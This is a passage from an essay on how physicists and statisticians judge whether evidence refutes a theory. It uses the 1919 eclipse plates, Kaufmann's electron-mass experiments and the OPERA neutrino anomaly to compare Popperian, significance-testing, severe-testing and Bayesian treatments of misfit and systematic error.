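Andrew Crommelin and Charles Davidson, of the Royal Observatory at Greenwich, took two telescopes to Sobral in northern Brazil. One was an astrographic telescope, which has a wide field of view, and the other was an auxiliary with a 4-inch lens. Eddington and the clockmaker Edwin Cottingham took another astrographic telescope to the island of Principe, off West Africa.

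Both teams photographed the stars around the eclipsed Sun on glass plates. They compared these with night-time photographs of the same stars, taken when the Sun was elsewhere in the sky, and measured how far each star had moved. The movements on the plates were around a hundredth of a millimetre. A change in the telescope's focus between the two photographs can also move the stars, by enlarging or shrinking the whole picture. This moves the outermost stars most, whereas gravity moves the innermost ones most, so astronomers can separate the two effects if they have enough stars at different distances from the Sun.

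Dyson, Eddington and Davidson (1920), in *A Determination of the Deflection of Light by the Sun's Gravitational Field*, report a deflection of 1.98 ± 0.12 arc-seconds for the 4-inch telescope, from seven plates showing seven stars each. At Principe, cloud left only two good plates with five stars each, which gave 1.61 ± 0.30. The Sobral astrographic plates gave 0.93, with no stated error. The errors are probable errors, like Poor's, and the table below gives the matching standard deviations.

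| Telescope | Deflection at the Sun's edge | Sigma | Misfit with 1.75 | Misfit with 0.87 | Likelihood ratio, Einstein to Newton |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sobral 4-inch | 1.98 | 0.18 | 1.3 sigma | 6.2 sigma | 120 million |
| Principe | 1.61 | 0.44 | 0.3 sigma | 1.7 sigma | 3.8 |
| Sobral astrographic | 0.93 | not stated | | | |

If the errors are normally distributed, the ratio for the 4-inch telescope is $e^{(6.24^2 - 1.29^2)/2}$. Under the fatter-tailed error model from the falling-ball example, it falls to about 6,000. The Principe plates add very little.

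### The plates that Dyson set aside

Crommelin and Davidson developed four of the Sobral astrographic plates at three in the morning on 30 May and found the stars out of focus. In a note from that night, they blamed the Sun's heat for distorting the mirror that fed light into the telescope, and wrote, "It seems doubtful whether much can be got from these plates." The focus had been good two nights before the eclipse, and it was good again in July, when they took the comparison photographs without having adjusted the telescope.

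The difficulty was that nobody knew whether the heat had only blurred the images or had also changed their scale. The astronomers measured these plates only in the north–south direction, because the east–west measurements were too poor to be worth much. On average, the result was

$$\alpha + 0.243\,e = 0.0435,$$

where $\alpha$ is the bending at a standard distance from the Sun and $e$ is the change of scale, both in turns of the measuring screw. One equation cannot fix two unknowns. Fitting the scale from the same plates gave $e$ = 0.082 and a deflection of 0.93 at the Sun's edge. If the scale had changed only by the 0.020 that the atmosphere and the Earth's motion would cause, the deflection was 1.52. The first figure is close to Newton's and the second is closer to Einstein's. Dyson and colleagues mention both, and give the plates little weight.

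In 1980 the philosophers John Earman and Clark Glymour accused Eddington of bias, partly because the expeditions had discarded the one instrument whose result matched the Newtonian prediction and kept Eddington's two cloudy plates. Kennefick (2007), in *Not Only Because of Theory*, uses the letters and worksheets to answer the charge. The Greenwich team under Dyson analysed the Sobral plates, apparently without Eddington. Dyson was sceptical of general relativity and later wrote that the result was contrary to his expectations. His first draft averaged the results of the two Sobral telescopes, which gave 1.83, very near Einstein's value. Eddington objected that it was arbitrary to improve the agreement by including a result that disagreed.

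This clears Eddington of the particular charge. The note of 30 May also shows that the observers distrusted the plates before anyone had measured them. But the decision to set the plates aside came later, when Dyson already knew their result, so the reasons for excluding them must be good enough independently of that result.

### The same plates with four different errors

Calculating a result's likelihood requires an estimate of its error, so anyone who wants to count the astrographic plates has to supply one. In *Nature* in 1919, Crommelin put the probable error at about 0.3, based on the disagreement among the plates, and said he also suspected a systematic error. Eddington told Dyson in a letter that the probable errors of both Sobral results were below 0.1. In 1980, Earman and Glymour used a standard deviation of 0.48, while the physicist Francis Everitt wrote ±0.05 and called the measurement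 very reliable-looking.

The table takes 0.93 as the reading and shows what follows from each choice. It treats Eddington's figure as exactly 0.1 and Everitt's as a probable error, like the Principe figure Everitt quotes beside it.

| Error assumed for the astrographic plates | Sigma | Astrographic plates alone | All three telescopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earman and Glymour | 0.48 | 4.3 to 1 for Newton | 110 million to 1 for Einstein |
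| Crommelin | 0.44 | 5.4 to 1 for Newton | 86 million to 1 for Einstein |
| Eddington | 0.15 | 4 million to 1 for Newton | 115 to 1 for Einstein |
| Everitt | 0.074 | $10^{26}$ to 1 for Newton | $10^{17}$ to 1 for Newton |

By Earman and Glymour's own figure, the plates Dyson discarded roughly cancel the ones Eddington kept, so the data from the 4-inch telescope determine the result. Earman and Glymour guessed that keeping all the data would put the best estimate between the two predictions. Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody (2020), in *The 1919 Eclipse Results That Verified General Relativity and Their Later Detractors*, did the calculation and found that every standard way of weighting the data gives a value slightly above Einstein's. With the errors in the first row, the value is 1.82.

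They also trace the 0.48 to the scatter among the 18 values that the 16 astrographic plates yielded, which run from 0 to 1.91. Scatter measures how far a single plate strays. If the plates erred independently, their average would be more precise by a factor of $\sqrt{18}$, with a standard deviation of 0.11, which is probably what Eddington had in mind. But averaging does not remove a change of scale that all the plates share. The random error of the average is therefore too small to use as the total error, and nobody had a sound figure for the shared part. Everitt's ±0.05 is unexplained.

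The Principe result also depends on the scale of the plates. The eclipse plates showed too few stars for Eddington to work out the scale from them, so he used photographs of another part of the sky, taken at Oxford and on Principe. He averaged the values from five comparisons. Dyson and colleagues point out that the largest of the five would have lowered the deflection by 0.52, to 1.09. That deflection would have favoured Newton by 2.7 to 1.

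In 1978 staff at the Royal Greenwich Observatory remeasured the surviving Sobral plates on a modern machine, in both directions, and Geoffrey Harvey published the results the next year. The 4-inch plates gave 1.90 ± 0.11 and the astrographic plates 1.55 ± 0.34 (standard errors). The combined value, 1.87 ± 0.13, is 0.9 sigma from Einstein's prediction and 7.7 from Newton's. Harvey did not use exactly the same plates and stars as the original team, but the new astrographic value is close to the alternative 1.52, and Kennefick reasonably takes this as a sign that the scale had hardly changed. The low value of 1919 came from the analysis. The astrographic plates, which had seemed to support Newton, mildly support Einstein, with a likelihood ratio of about 6 to 1.

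### Popper's intervals and Popper's rule

Popper, a teenager in Vienna at the time of the eclipse, made this test his model of good science. In a 1953 lecture, printed in *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963), he said he was impressed by the risk in Einstein's prediction. The theory was incompatible with results that everyone before Einstein would have expected, and a clear absence of the effect would have refuted it. The theories of Freud and Adler, by contrast, seemed to him able to explain whatever a patient did.

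Based on the measurement errors, if the true deflection had been the Newtonian 0.87 arcseconds, the 4-inch telescope at Sobral would have had about 1 chance in 8,000 of giving a reading as close to Einstein's 1.75 as it did. For the Principe measurement, the chance was about 1 in 27.

In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* Popper treats a measurement as an interval. An observer can tell only that a pointer lies between two marks, not exactly where it stands, and the edges of the interval are also slightly uncertain. A more precise theory allows a smaller range of outcomes, so it is easier to refute. Popper therefore advises scientists to measure as precisely as possible and to prefer theories that allow precise measurement.

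Treating a measurement as an interval does not settle how large a misfit counts as refutation, as the 1919 eclipse shows. The 4-inch result of 1.98 ± 0.12 arcseconds gives an interval from 1.86 to 2.10, which excludes both Einstein's prediction of 1.75 and the Newtonian 0.87. If falling outside the interval meant refutation, the observation would have refuted both theories. But 0.12 is a probable error, and half of all correct predictions fall outside an interval of that width. To keep Einstein's theory and reject Newton's, the interval must extend more than 1.3 sigma but less than 6.2 sigma from the reading.

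Popper met the same problem when he turned to probability, since a probability hypothesis excludes no finite set of observations. He proposed a methodological rule that scientists should never explain a reproducible effect as a run of accidents, and so should treat extremely improbable outcomes as though the hypothesis prohibited them. He answered the objection that improbable things do happen by saying that nobody can repeat them at will, and that a deviation nobody can reproduce isn't a physical effect. He acknowledged that the rule was a decision, and it doesn't specify the probability below which an outcome counts as prohibited.

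Popper also required reproducibility before a theory counts as refuted. In a passage quoted in Deborah Mayo's *Comment on Falsification*, on her blog Error Statistics, he says scientists should not reject a theory because of "a few stray basic statements contradicting" it, and should wait for a reproducible effect. By that standard, the 1919 observations alone did not refute the Newtonian figure. Dyson and colleagues expected that astronomers would want to repeat the observation. An American team measured the deflection again at the Australian eclipse of September 1922 and supported the first result. Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody report that only then did Dyson accept that no hidden systematic error had spoiled it. Unlike a small probability calculated from one set of plates, repetition by other people with other telescopes guards against the kind of fault that ruined the astrographic plates.

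### From a rule to a number

Statisticians already had a way to decide when a result is too improbable under a hypothesis. A significance test takes one hypothesis and computes the p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as far from the prediction as the one obtained if the hypothesis is true. If the p-value falls below a threshold fixed beforehand, the tester rejects the hypothesis. The usual threshold is 5%, which corresponds to a misfit of 1.96 sigma for normal errors.

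The 4-inch telescope's measurement gives a p-value of about 4 in 10 billion for Newton's deflection, which is half of Einstein's, and 20% for Einstein's. A test with any threshold between 1.3 and 6.2 sigma would reject Newton's value but not Einstein's, so the exact threshold hardly matters. The Principe measurement gives p-values of about 10% for Newton's value and 75% for Einstein's, so a test at the 5% level rejects neither.

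D'Agostini regards significance tests as an attempt to put Popper's idea into practice. He thinks the attempt fails because it substitutes "improbable" for "impossible" in an argument that works only with "impossible". He argues that the two differ in kind as well as degree, as his example of the honest lottery winner was meant to show.

His example of three number generators, one of which had produced the number 3, shows how far a test can mislead. The test gives 0.3% for the first generator, which is the chance that it produces a number at least that extreme. Bayes' theorem gives 2.3%, which is the chance that it produced this 3, given the two other generators and equal odds at the start. The test's figure also depends on which numbers count as extreme, and falls to 0.13% if only large positive numbers do. The test cannot help choose between the other two generators, but the Bayes factor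 of 1.4 slightly favours one of them, and later evidence can strengthen that preference.

The gap is wider in D'Agostini's medical example. An HIV test always detects an infection and wrongly flags 0.2% of healthy people. If one Italian in 600 is infected, a positive result for a randomly chosen Italian multiplies the odds of infection, about 1 to 600, by 500. This gives odds of 0.83, or a 45% chance of infection. Many people instead conclude that the chance of being healthy is 0.2%.

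Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody mistake a p-value for the probability that a hypothesis is true. They explain their p-value of 0.100 by saying that the Principe results are consistent with the Newtonian prediction "with 10% probability". But someone who starts with equal odds on Einstein and Newton and sees only the Principe plates should give Newton a probability of 21%, because the likelihood ratio is 3.8 in Einstein's favour. For the 4-inch telescope the confusion does no harm, because both the p-value and Newton's probability are tiny.

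D'Agostini also objects that a p-value counts results nobody observed, namely all the more extreme ones, and that it can depend on the experimenter's intentions. If someone draws balls from a box and some are white, the p-value depends on whether they planned to make a fixed number of draws or to continue until a fixed number of white balls had appeared, even though the balls drawn are the same. The likelihoods under the two plans differ only by a constant factor, so a Bayesian draws the same conclusion from both. D'Agostini admits that a measure of misfit is useful as a rough guide to whether a better hypothesis is worth looking for.

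### Refutation with no rival in view

Mayo accepts the logic but rejects the conclusion drawn from it. In her post she answers the philosopher Elliott Sober, who doubted that "falsification" is the right word once a hypothesis no longer strictly implies the observation. She replies that if refutation required strict implication, scientists could criticize only trivial claims. Observations are themselves liable to error, so the refuting effect is also a hypothesis that scientists have to test before they use it.

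Mayo (2018), in *More Auditing*, judges evidence by the method that produced it. She holds that if a procedure very rarely rejects a true hypothesis, a rejection is evidence against the hypothesis in the respect tested. If the procedure could hardly ever have rejected the hypothesis, passing is no evidence for it. She calls this severe testing, and it does not involve assigning a probability to the hypothesis.

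Mayo's criterion explains why the discarded plates matter so much. A plain likelihood for the 4-inch plates is the same whatever happened to the others, but Mayo has to ask how often the whole procedure, including the choice of which plates to keep, would reject a true prediction of 0.87. If the Greenwich team would have kept the blurred plates had they shown 1.75, the procedure was more likely to mislead than the 4-inch sigma suggests. The note written on the night of 30 May is good evidence on this point because it gives a reason to distrust the blurred plates that doesn't depend on the result. A careful Bayesian can also allow for selection by including the choice of plates in the model that gives the likelihood. Users of Bayes factors can easily forget this step, which is central to Mayo's approach.

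Mayo also asks where new theories come from if scientists must divide all their probability among the hypotheses they already have. She asks why anyone would look for a rival to Newton's theory if it had a probability of 0.99, and what probability relativity had before anyone thought of it. The statistician George Box, whom she discusses, similarly worried that three models might receive probabilities of 0.001, 0.001 and 0.998 while a fourth, unknown to the investigator, was a thousand times more probable than the best of them. He therefore used Bayesian methods to estimate quantities within a model and significance tests to criticise the model.

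Gelman and Shalizi (2013), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, take much the same position as Bayesians. They propose fitting a model, simulating data from it or working out its other consequences, and comparing these with the real data, rather than only updating the probabilities of competing models. If the model's consequences disagree with the data, the model is at fault, even if no one has a better one.

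Gelman and Shalizi's example is a model of how Americans vote. It let some states lean more Republican than others but assumed that income had the same effect everywhere. Gelman and his co-workers plotted the fitted curves against the survey answers in each state and saw that they didn't match. They then let the effect of income vary, and found the gap between rich and poor voters is much wider in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. They never calculated the probability that either model was true. Gelman and Shalizi say everyone in social science knows that every model is false and that enough data will reject any of them. The check is meant to show where a model fails.

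The third row of the error table shows why such checks are necessary. With Eddington's error for the astrographic plates, the three telescopes average 1.38 ± 0.11, which is 3.4 sigma below Einstein's prediction and 4.6 sigma above Newton's. A Bayesian who considers only those two theories and starts with equal odds ends up 99% sure of Einstein's, even though the data fit neither. The problem can be found without a rival theory by comparing two telescopes that stood side by side, whose results differ by 4.5 sigma. Eddington made this comparison in his letter to Dyson, where he called the two results "manifestly discordant". The error model was at fault because it did not allow for a wrong scale.

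Dyson and colleagues also made checks that the data could have failed. The 4-inch plates gave 1.94 arc-seconds from the north–south measurements and 2.06 from the east–west ones. The shifts of the seven stars decreased with distance from the Sun roughly as gravity requires, from 1.02 for the innermost, where Einstein's theory predicts 0.88, to 0.20 for the outermost, where it predicts 0.32. If the outer stars had shifted most, the astronomers would have had to suspect the telescope, even if the average had been exactly 1.75.

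Still, a model check doesn't show what to believe instead, and the rival theory clearly mattered in 1919. Kennefick thinks that having a workable alternative made the astronomers more willing to declare Newton refuted. A commenter on Mayo's post, arguing as a Bayesian, suggests a way to use a rival theory without assuming that the list of rivals is complete. Leaving theories out can only raise the probabilities of those that remain, so the probability of Newton's figure when compared with Einstein's alone is an upper limit. Someone who began with equal odds and saw the 4-inch result should give Newton's half deflection less than one chance in 100 million, and adding theories later can't raise that. Einstein's high probability is less secure, because a new competitor can always lower it. This is a numerical version of Popper's asymmetry, in which evidence can refute a theory but never establish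 it.

As in the falling-ball example, the size of a misfit also limits how strongly the data could favor any rival theory, even an undiscovered one. With normal errors, the Bayes factor against a theory that misses by $z$ sigma is at most $e^{z^2/2}$.

| Misfit | p-value | Largest Bayes factor for any rival |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 sigma (Einstein, 4-inch) | 0.20 | 2.3 |
| 1.7 sigma (Newton, Principe) | 0.10 | 4 |
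| 1.96 sigma | 0.05 | 7 |
| 3 sigma | 0.003 | 90 |
| 5 sigma | 6 in 10 million | 270,000 |
| 6.2 sigma (Newton, 4-inch) | 4 in 10 billion | 280 million |

Read this way, a threshold in sigmas is a judgment about how improbable the unseen alternatives are. A scientist who rejects at 5% is acting as if some rival were at least one-seventh as probable as the theory under test. That may be sensible for a doubtful claim, but it was far too lenient a standard for overthrowing Newton. Someone who put the odds against any rival at 1,000 to 1 should wait for at least 3.7 sigma. The 4-inch result easily exceeds that if its errors are normal. Under the fatter-tailed model, the largest factor by which the result could raise a rival's odds falls to about 17,000, and a fault shared by all seven plates would lower it further.

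## Kaufmann's electrons: an error shared by every reading

Einstein's earlier theory, special relativity, seemed to be refuted within a year of its publication in 1905. The German physicist Walter Kaufmann had measured how an electron's mass grows with its speed, and his results disagreed with the relativistic prediction. Kaufmann (1906) wrote in *Über die Konstitution des Elektrons* that the results "clearly decide against the correctness of Lorentz's and hence also Einstein's theory". The translation comes from *Hazy spots on photographic plates*, a history of the early experiments on electron mass.

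In 1881 the British physicist J. J. Thomson showed that a moving charged sphere behaves as if it had extra mass, because its motion creates a magnetic field that acts back on it. By 1900 many physicists thought that at least part of the electron's mass arose in this way. How fast the mass should grow with speed depended on the shape of the moving electron. Max Abraham, Kaufmann's colleague at Göttingen, assumed that it stays a rigid sphere. The Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz assumed that it contracts in its direction of motion. Alfred Bucherer assumed that it also bulges sideways, so that its volume stays the same.

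Einstein made no assumption about shape. He started from two principles, that the laws of physics are the same for all observers in uniform motion and that light has the same speed whatever its source is doing. These led to the same formula as Lorentz's,

$$m = \frac{m_0}{\sqrt{1 - v^2/c^2}},$$

where $m_0$ is the mass at rest, $v$ the electron's speed and $c$ the speed of light. The mass here is the electron's resistance to a sideways push. At 90% of the speed of light it is 2.29 times the rest mass, whereas Abraham's formula gives 1.82 and Bucherer's gives 1.74.

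### Five plates and 49 points

Kaufmann used a speck of radium bromide, which emits fast electrons, or beta rays, at many different speeds. The electrons passed through an electric and a magnetic field in a vacuum and struck a photographic plate. The two fields pushed them in perpendicular directions. Slower electrons bent further than faster ones, so their marks formed a curve.

For small deflections, the electric displacement $y$ and the magnetic displacement $z$ follow

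$$y \propto \frac{e}{m}\,\frac{E}{v^2}, \qquad z \propto \frac{e}{m}\,\frac{B}{v},$$

where $e$ is the electron's charge and $E$ and $B$ are the strengths of the fields. A point on the curve supplies both displacements, and solving for the two unknowns gives

$$v \propto \frac{z}{y}\,\frac{E}{B}, \qquad \frac{e}{m} \propto \frac{z^2}{y}\,\frac{E}{B^2}.$$

Physicists took the charge to be the same at every speed, so a fall in $e/m$ meant a rise in mass.

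Each plate needed 40 to 48 hours of exposure, and the 1906 experiment produced five plates with 49 usable points. Kaufmann was a careful experimenter. In the first series, in 1901, he measured every point ten times and had students repeat the work. He also reversed the fields halfway through each exposure, so that the plate showed two curves, which would be mirror images if the apparatus had stayed stable. In 1906 he compared the theories with the data in three ways, and the Lorentz–Einstein formula came out worst each time, while Abraham's and Bucherer's both survived.

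### How physicists answered

Some physicists accepted Kaufmann's verdict against Lorentz's electron. Ehrenfest (1906), in *Zur Stabilitätsfrage bei den Bucherer-Langevin-Elektronen*, treated that electron as excluded and the choice between Abraham's and Bucherer's as open. Lorentz was disheartened, according to the editorial notes in *The Collected Papers of Albert Einstein*, which cite his letter of March 1906 to Henri Poincaré. Wilhelm Röntgen, however, reportedly thought the observations too inaccurate to decide anything.

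Max Planck repeated the analysis using the full equations of motion, which Kaufmann had simplified by reducing the measured deflections to infinitely small ones. *Heuristics versus Norms* (Potters, 2019) reports that the change made no significant difference, and Abraham's theory was still closer to the data than relativity was. But Abraham's theory missed too, and Planck argued that the data could favour it decisively only if its misfit were small compared with that of relativity, which it wasn't. A year later he found that some of the points implied electrons moving faster than light, which suggested to him that radiation had ionized the air left in the vessel. Ionized air conducts electricity, so it could have altered the field between the charged plates.

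Einstein discussed the case in a 1907 review of relativity, available in English in *The Collected Papers of Albert Einstein*. He wrote that the deviations were systematic and well outside Kaufmann's limits of error, although the difficulty of the experiment might incline one to call the agreement satisfactory. Planck's recalculation had shown that Kaufmann's arithmetic was correct. Einstein concluded that either there was an unrecognized source of error or the foundations of relativity did not correspond to the facts, and that only a more diverse body of observations could settle which.

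Einstein also conceded that the data seemed to favour Abraham and Bucherer, but thought that their theories deserved a "rather small probability". *The Collected Papers of Albert Einstein* quotes his reason, which was that their assumptions about the moving electron had no support from theories covering a wider range of phenomena. This reason does not depend on Kaufmann's plates. In Bayesian terms, Einstein gave the rival theories a low prior probability, and this defends relativity only if the evidence against it is weak enough for a prior to outweigh.

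### A decade of further plates

Einstein (1906), in *On a Method for the Determination of the Ratio of the Transverse*, and Planck, in his reanalysis, suggested switching from beta rays to cathode rays, the slower electrons produced in a discharge tube. They pointed out that the voltage driving these rays can be measured as well as the two deflections, which gives a further relation to test.

Bucherer also used beta rays but crossed the electric and magnetic fields, so that both deflected the electrons along the same line. He took one measurement from each of about five plates and used each theory to calculate the $e/m$ of a slow electron. The correct theory should give the same value for every plate. The Lorentz–Einstein formula came closest to this, giving about 1.705 in the units of the day ($10^7$ electromagnetic units per gram), against a modern value of 1.759. The values therefore agreed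 with one another but were all about 3% too low. In a letter to Einstein in September, Bucherer (1908) called the proof unassailable and admitted that it had surprised him, because he had trusted Kaufmann's measurements when he began the work.

Adolf Bestelmeyer was not convinced, because electrons that strayed from the intended path could shift and blur the curve, and Bucherer had not published the dimensions needed to check for them. Bucherer answered that the curves were sharp. In 1914 Günther Neumann repeated the experiment with much better instruments and got similar results, but could use only 26 of 55 plates. The curves became blurred above 75% of the speed of light, where the theories differ most.

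In 1916, almost a decade after Einstein's review, Charles-Eugène Guye and Charles Lavanchy published results based on more than 2,000 deflections of cathode rays. Their exposures lasted seconds, so the fields had little time to drift. The results also favoured the Lorentz–Einstein formula, but they covered only 23% to 48% of the speed of light, where that formula and Abraham's differ by less than 3%. The editorial notes in *The Collected Papers of Albert Einstein* count this work among the first generally accepted data.

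In 1938 C. T. Zahn and A. H. Spees reanalysed the classic experiments and showed that fairly sharp lines on a plate, which both Kaufmann and Bucherer had relied on, did not guarantee that the apparatus had worked properly. The early beta-ray experiments are good evidence that mass grows with speed, but poor evidence about which formula it follows. The historian Michel Janssen suspects that theoretical arguments did more than these measurements to win acceptance for the Lorentz–Einstein formula. Potters thinks this underrates the role of experiment.

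### What averaging leaves behind

Suppose an instrument reads too high or too low by a fixed amount $b$, the same for every reading. Reading number $i$ is then

$$x_i = \mu + b + \epsilon_i,$$

where $\mu$ is the true value and $\epsilon_i$ is the error peculiar to that reading, with standard deviation $\sigma$. As with the plates of 1919, averaging $n$ readings reduces the standard deviation of the separate errors to $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ but leaves the whole of $b$ in the average. If uncertainty about $b$ has a standard deviation of $\tau$, the variance of the mean is

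$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n} + \tau^2.$$

Take a scatter of 10 units, an offset uncertain by 3 units, and an average that misses the theory's prediction by 6 units:

| Readings | Sigma, ignoring the offset | Misfit | Sigma, with the offset | Misfit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.6 sigma | 10.4 | 0.6 sigma |
| 100 | 1 | 6 sigma | 3.2 | 1.9 sigma |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 60 sigma | 3.0 | 2.0 sigma |

With 100 readings, allowing for the offset reduces a 6-sigma misfit to 1.9 sigma. If the errors are normal, the largest Bayes factor any rival could gain falls from 66 million to 6. Collecting a hundred times as many readings barely helps, but an experimenter who has forgotten the offset will think the case against the theory has become overwhelming.

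The readings cannot reveal the problem either, because they scatter around their own average by the same amount whatever $b$ is. The shared error gives any two readings a correlation of $\tau^2/(\sigma^2+\tau^2)$, which is only 0.08 here but is enough to triple the error of an average of 100 readings.

If 100 readings came from ten instruments with independent offsets, ten readings from each, the sigma of their average would be 1.4 instead of 3.2. Einstein's request for more diverse observations was therefore better advice than a request for more plates from the same apparatus.

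Kaufmann was good at reducing errors specific to individual readings. Measuring each point ten times reduces the error of placing a crosshair on a blurred line, and having students repeat the work can correct for one observer's habits. Checking that the curves are mirror images can reveal a field that drifts during the exposure, but the curves remain mirror images if the electric field is too weak in both directions. Comparison with an accepted value of $e/m$ for slow electrons should have been a better check, but the value Kaufmann used was about 6% higher than the modern one.

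If the electric field had been 5% weaker than Kaufmann believed, the equations for $v$ and $e/m$ would have given speeds that were all 5% too high and masses that were all 5% too low. The table shows the result for electrons that obey the relativistic formula exactly, with masses given as multiples of a correctly known rest mass.

| True speed | Calculated speed | Calculated mass | Abraham's prediction at that speed | Relativity's prediction at that speed |
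|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 *c* | 0.735 *c* | 1.33 | 1.34 | 1.47 |
| 0.80 *c* | 0.840 *c* | 1.59 | 1.57 | 1.84 |
| 0.90 *c* | 0.945 *c* | 2.18 | 2.16 | 3.06 |

A single moderate error in one field strength would make relativistic electrons look almost exactly like Abraham's, so a false theory would appear to fit better than a true one at every point on the curve. Nobody has shown that this happened to Kaufmann's plates, which did not fit Abraham's theory perfectly either.

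### Can a fixed error have a probability?

The variance formula treats $b$ as if it came from a probability distribution of width $\tau$. But if Kaufmann's field was wrong, it was wrong by some definite amount, and a thousand more plates from the same apparatus might all have shared that error.

This is no obstacle for a Bayesian, because Bayesian probability expresses how strongly someone believes something given what they know, and people can be unsure of a fixed number. D'Agostini (1996), in *A Theory of Measurement Uncertainty Based on Conditional Probability*, builds a general method on this idea. He treats the true value and every unknown feature of the apparatus, such as a badly set zero or an imperfect calibration, as possible causes of the reading. He first works out what the reading implies about the true value for each possible state of the apparatus, then averages the results,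 giving more weight to the more believable states.

In D'Agostini's main example, the unknown feature is the instrument's zero point. The maker has calibrated it, so the error is probably near zero, and a normal distribution of width $\sigma_Z$ describes the remaining doubt. If every true value is equally believable beforehand, the true value has a normal distribution around the reading with variance $\sigma_0^2 + \sigma_Z^2$, where $\sigma_0$ is the width of the ordinary scatter. This is the formula used above for a single reading. D'Agostini remarks that physicists use it constantly, although conventional statistics cannot justify it.

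The objection comes from frequentists, who define a probability as the proportion of times that something happens in a long series of repetitions. If the offset is the same in every repetition, then it lies between −3 and +3 either always or never, and a standard deviation of 3 does not describe any actual variation. In 1980, however, the International Bureau of Weights and Measures recommended dividing uncertainties into those evaluated by statistical methods and those evaluated by other means, and treating both as variances. Critics complained that conventional statistics did not support this, but the International Organization for Standardization adopted it in its guide, which explicitly bases the second kind on degrees of belief.

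A frequentist can accept the formula by imagining a different series, of many laboratories that each build and calibrate their own apparatus, so that the offset varies from one laboratory to the next. On the figures in the first table, with 100 readings each, laboratories that ignored their offsets would reject a true theory 54% of the time at the 5% significance level. Even with a 5-sigma threshold, 11% of them would reject it, instead of 6 in 10 million. The weakness of this answer is that Kaufmann's apparatus was nearly the only one of its kind, so nobody could observe how much such offsets varied.

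Another possibility is to assign the offset no probability and state how large it would need to be for the theory to fit the data. In the example, an average 6 units from the prediction falls within 2 sigma of it only if the offset is at least 4 units. This shows how large an offset anyone who keeps the theory must accept, but not whether an offset that large is plausible.

To interpret Kaufmann's result, a Bayesian has to put a number on the uncertainty about the field. Suppose that relativity needs the field to be 5% weaker than Kaufmann thought, that Abraham's theory needs no error at all, and that the possible error has a normal distribution centred on zero. If the standard deviation is 1%, the plates favour Abraham's theory by about 270,000 to 1, and Einstein's doubts about that theory would have had to be enormous to outweigh this evidence. If it is 3%, the factor is only 4, and someone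 who had thought relativity ten times more probable than Abraham's theory should still prefer relativity.

The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how well Kaufmann knew the field. This makes the method easy to abuse, because a defender of relativity could choose an uncertainty of 3% after seeing the misfit. Bayes' theorem limits the abuse, since anyone who keeps the theory must accept what it implies about the apparatus. In the example with 100 readings, someone certain of the theory must conclude that the offset is about 5.4 units, give or take 0.9. In Kaufmann's case, they would have to conclude that the field was about 5% too weak, which another experimenter could check by measuring the field or improving the vacuum.

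### Problematic but not refuted

The Oxford physicist David Deutsch rejects assigning probabilities to theories or to unknown errors. In *The Logic of Experimental Tests, Particularly of Everettian Quantum Theory* (2016), he develops a version of Popper's philosophy in which scientific theories are explanations and scientists use experiments to look for flaws in them. An explanation is bad if it seems not to account for what it should explain, conflicts with other good explanations, or could easily be adapted to account for anything. A result that a theory seems unable to explain makes the theory problematic. The theory is refuted, always provisionally, only when a good rival explanation accounts for the same things or more.

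An estimate of error is part of this scheme because every experiment relies on an explanation of how its apparatus works. Deutsch imagines a cook trying to divide dough into equal pieces with a kitchen scale. If a laboratory balance later shows that one piece outweighs all the others combined, something is wrong with the account of how the cook divided the dough, since anyone would have noticed. Something is also wrong if the pieces are exactly equal, because a kitchen scale is not that precise. The estimated error is the size beyond which a discovered error would cast doubt on the explanation of the apparatus.

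Deutsch argues that a systematic error estimate can mean nothing else. An estimate of 3 units, for example, cannot be a strict limit, because readings of 100 and 102 would then place the true value between 99 and 103, within 2 units of their average. The more the readings disagreed, the more precise the answer would become, which is absurd for an error that repetition cannot reduce. Deutsch says the estimate cannot be a probability either, because further readings from the same instrument would then improve the result, which in this case they cannot do. Theories about unknown errors add nothing to what we know about the quantity, because "knowledge cannot be obtained from ignorance".

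The argument against a strict limit is sound, but the argument against a probability works only if each reading has its own independent error. D'Agostini's offset has a probability distribution, but every reading shares it, so repetition never brings the error of the average below $\tau$. Deutsch thinks a probability cannot behave this way. A better objection to the model is that the value chosen for $\tau$ may have little basis, as in Kaufmann's case.

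Deutsch's account of refutation fits Einstein's review more closely. Einstein acknowledged that Kaufmann's plates made relativity problematic. Abraham's theory explained the plates better, but its rigid electron did not explain why experiments had failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. Lorentz had introduced his contracting electron partly to explain that failure, which Einstein's principles made inevitable. Because Abraham's theory did not explain everything that relativity explained, it could not refute relativity by Deutsch's rule. Einstein gave Abraham's theory a small probability for much the same reason.

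The rule also forbids scientists to dismiss a misfit merely by calling it an error. They must explain the error and expose the explanation to criticism too. Planck did this by proposing that ionized air was responsible, which accounted for the impossible speeds and gave experimenters something to test. A small controversy followed, in which Kaufmann defended the measurements. Einstein suggested an unrecognized source of error, which did not explain the misfit, so the problem remained, and he did not claim otherwise in 1907.

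Deutsch's rule has the disadvantage of not specifying how large a discrepancy must be to count as a problem. He accepts this, and expects scientists who disagree to repeat the experiment or test other assumptions about the apparatus. But a 2-sigma misfit and a 20-sigma misfit should not have the same effect on a research programme, and physicists in 1906 had to decide how seriously to take Kaufmann's plates before anyone had done another experiment. Planck was already making a judgment of degree when he compared how badly the two theories fit the data.

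## Neutrinos that seemed faster than light: allowing for faults nobody has listed

Physicists can allow for a shared error, like the one that may have misled Kaufmann, only if they have thought of it. In September 2011 the OPERA collaboration, which ran a neutrino detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in central Italy, reported that neutrinos from CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, had arrived sooner than light would have. The team had listed a dozen possible sources of systematic error and estimated the size of each. Even with all of them included, the result was 6.2 sigma from the prediction of special relativity. The team later traced the discrepancy to two faults that were not on the list, a loose connector and a clock that ran slightly fast.

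### Timing a flight of 2.4 milliseconds

Neutrinos have very little mass and pass easily through rock. At the energy of CERN's beam, relativity predicts that they travel slower than light by less than one part in $10^{19}$. Light takes 2.4 milliseconds to cover the 730 km from CERN to Gran Sasso, so the neutrinos' predicted lead over light is zero, to within far less than any clock can measure.

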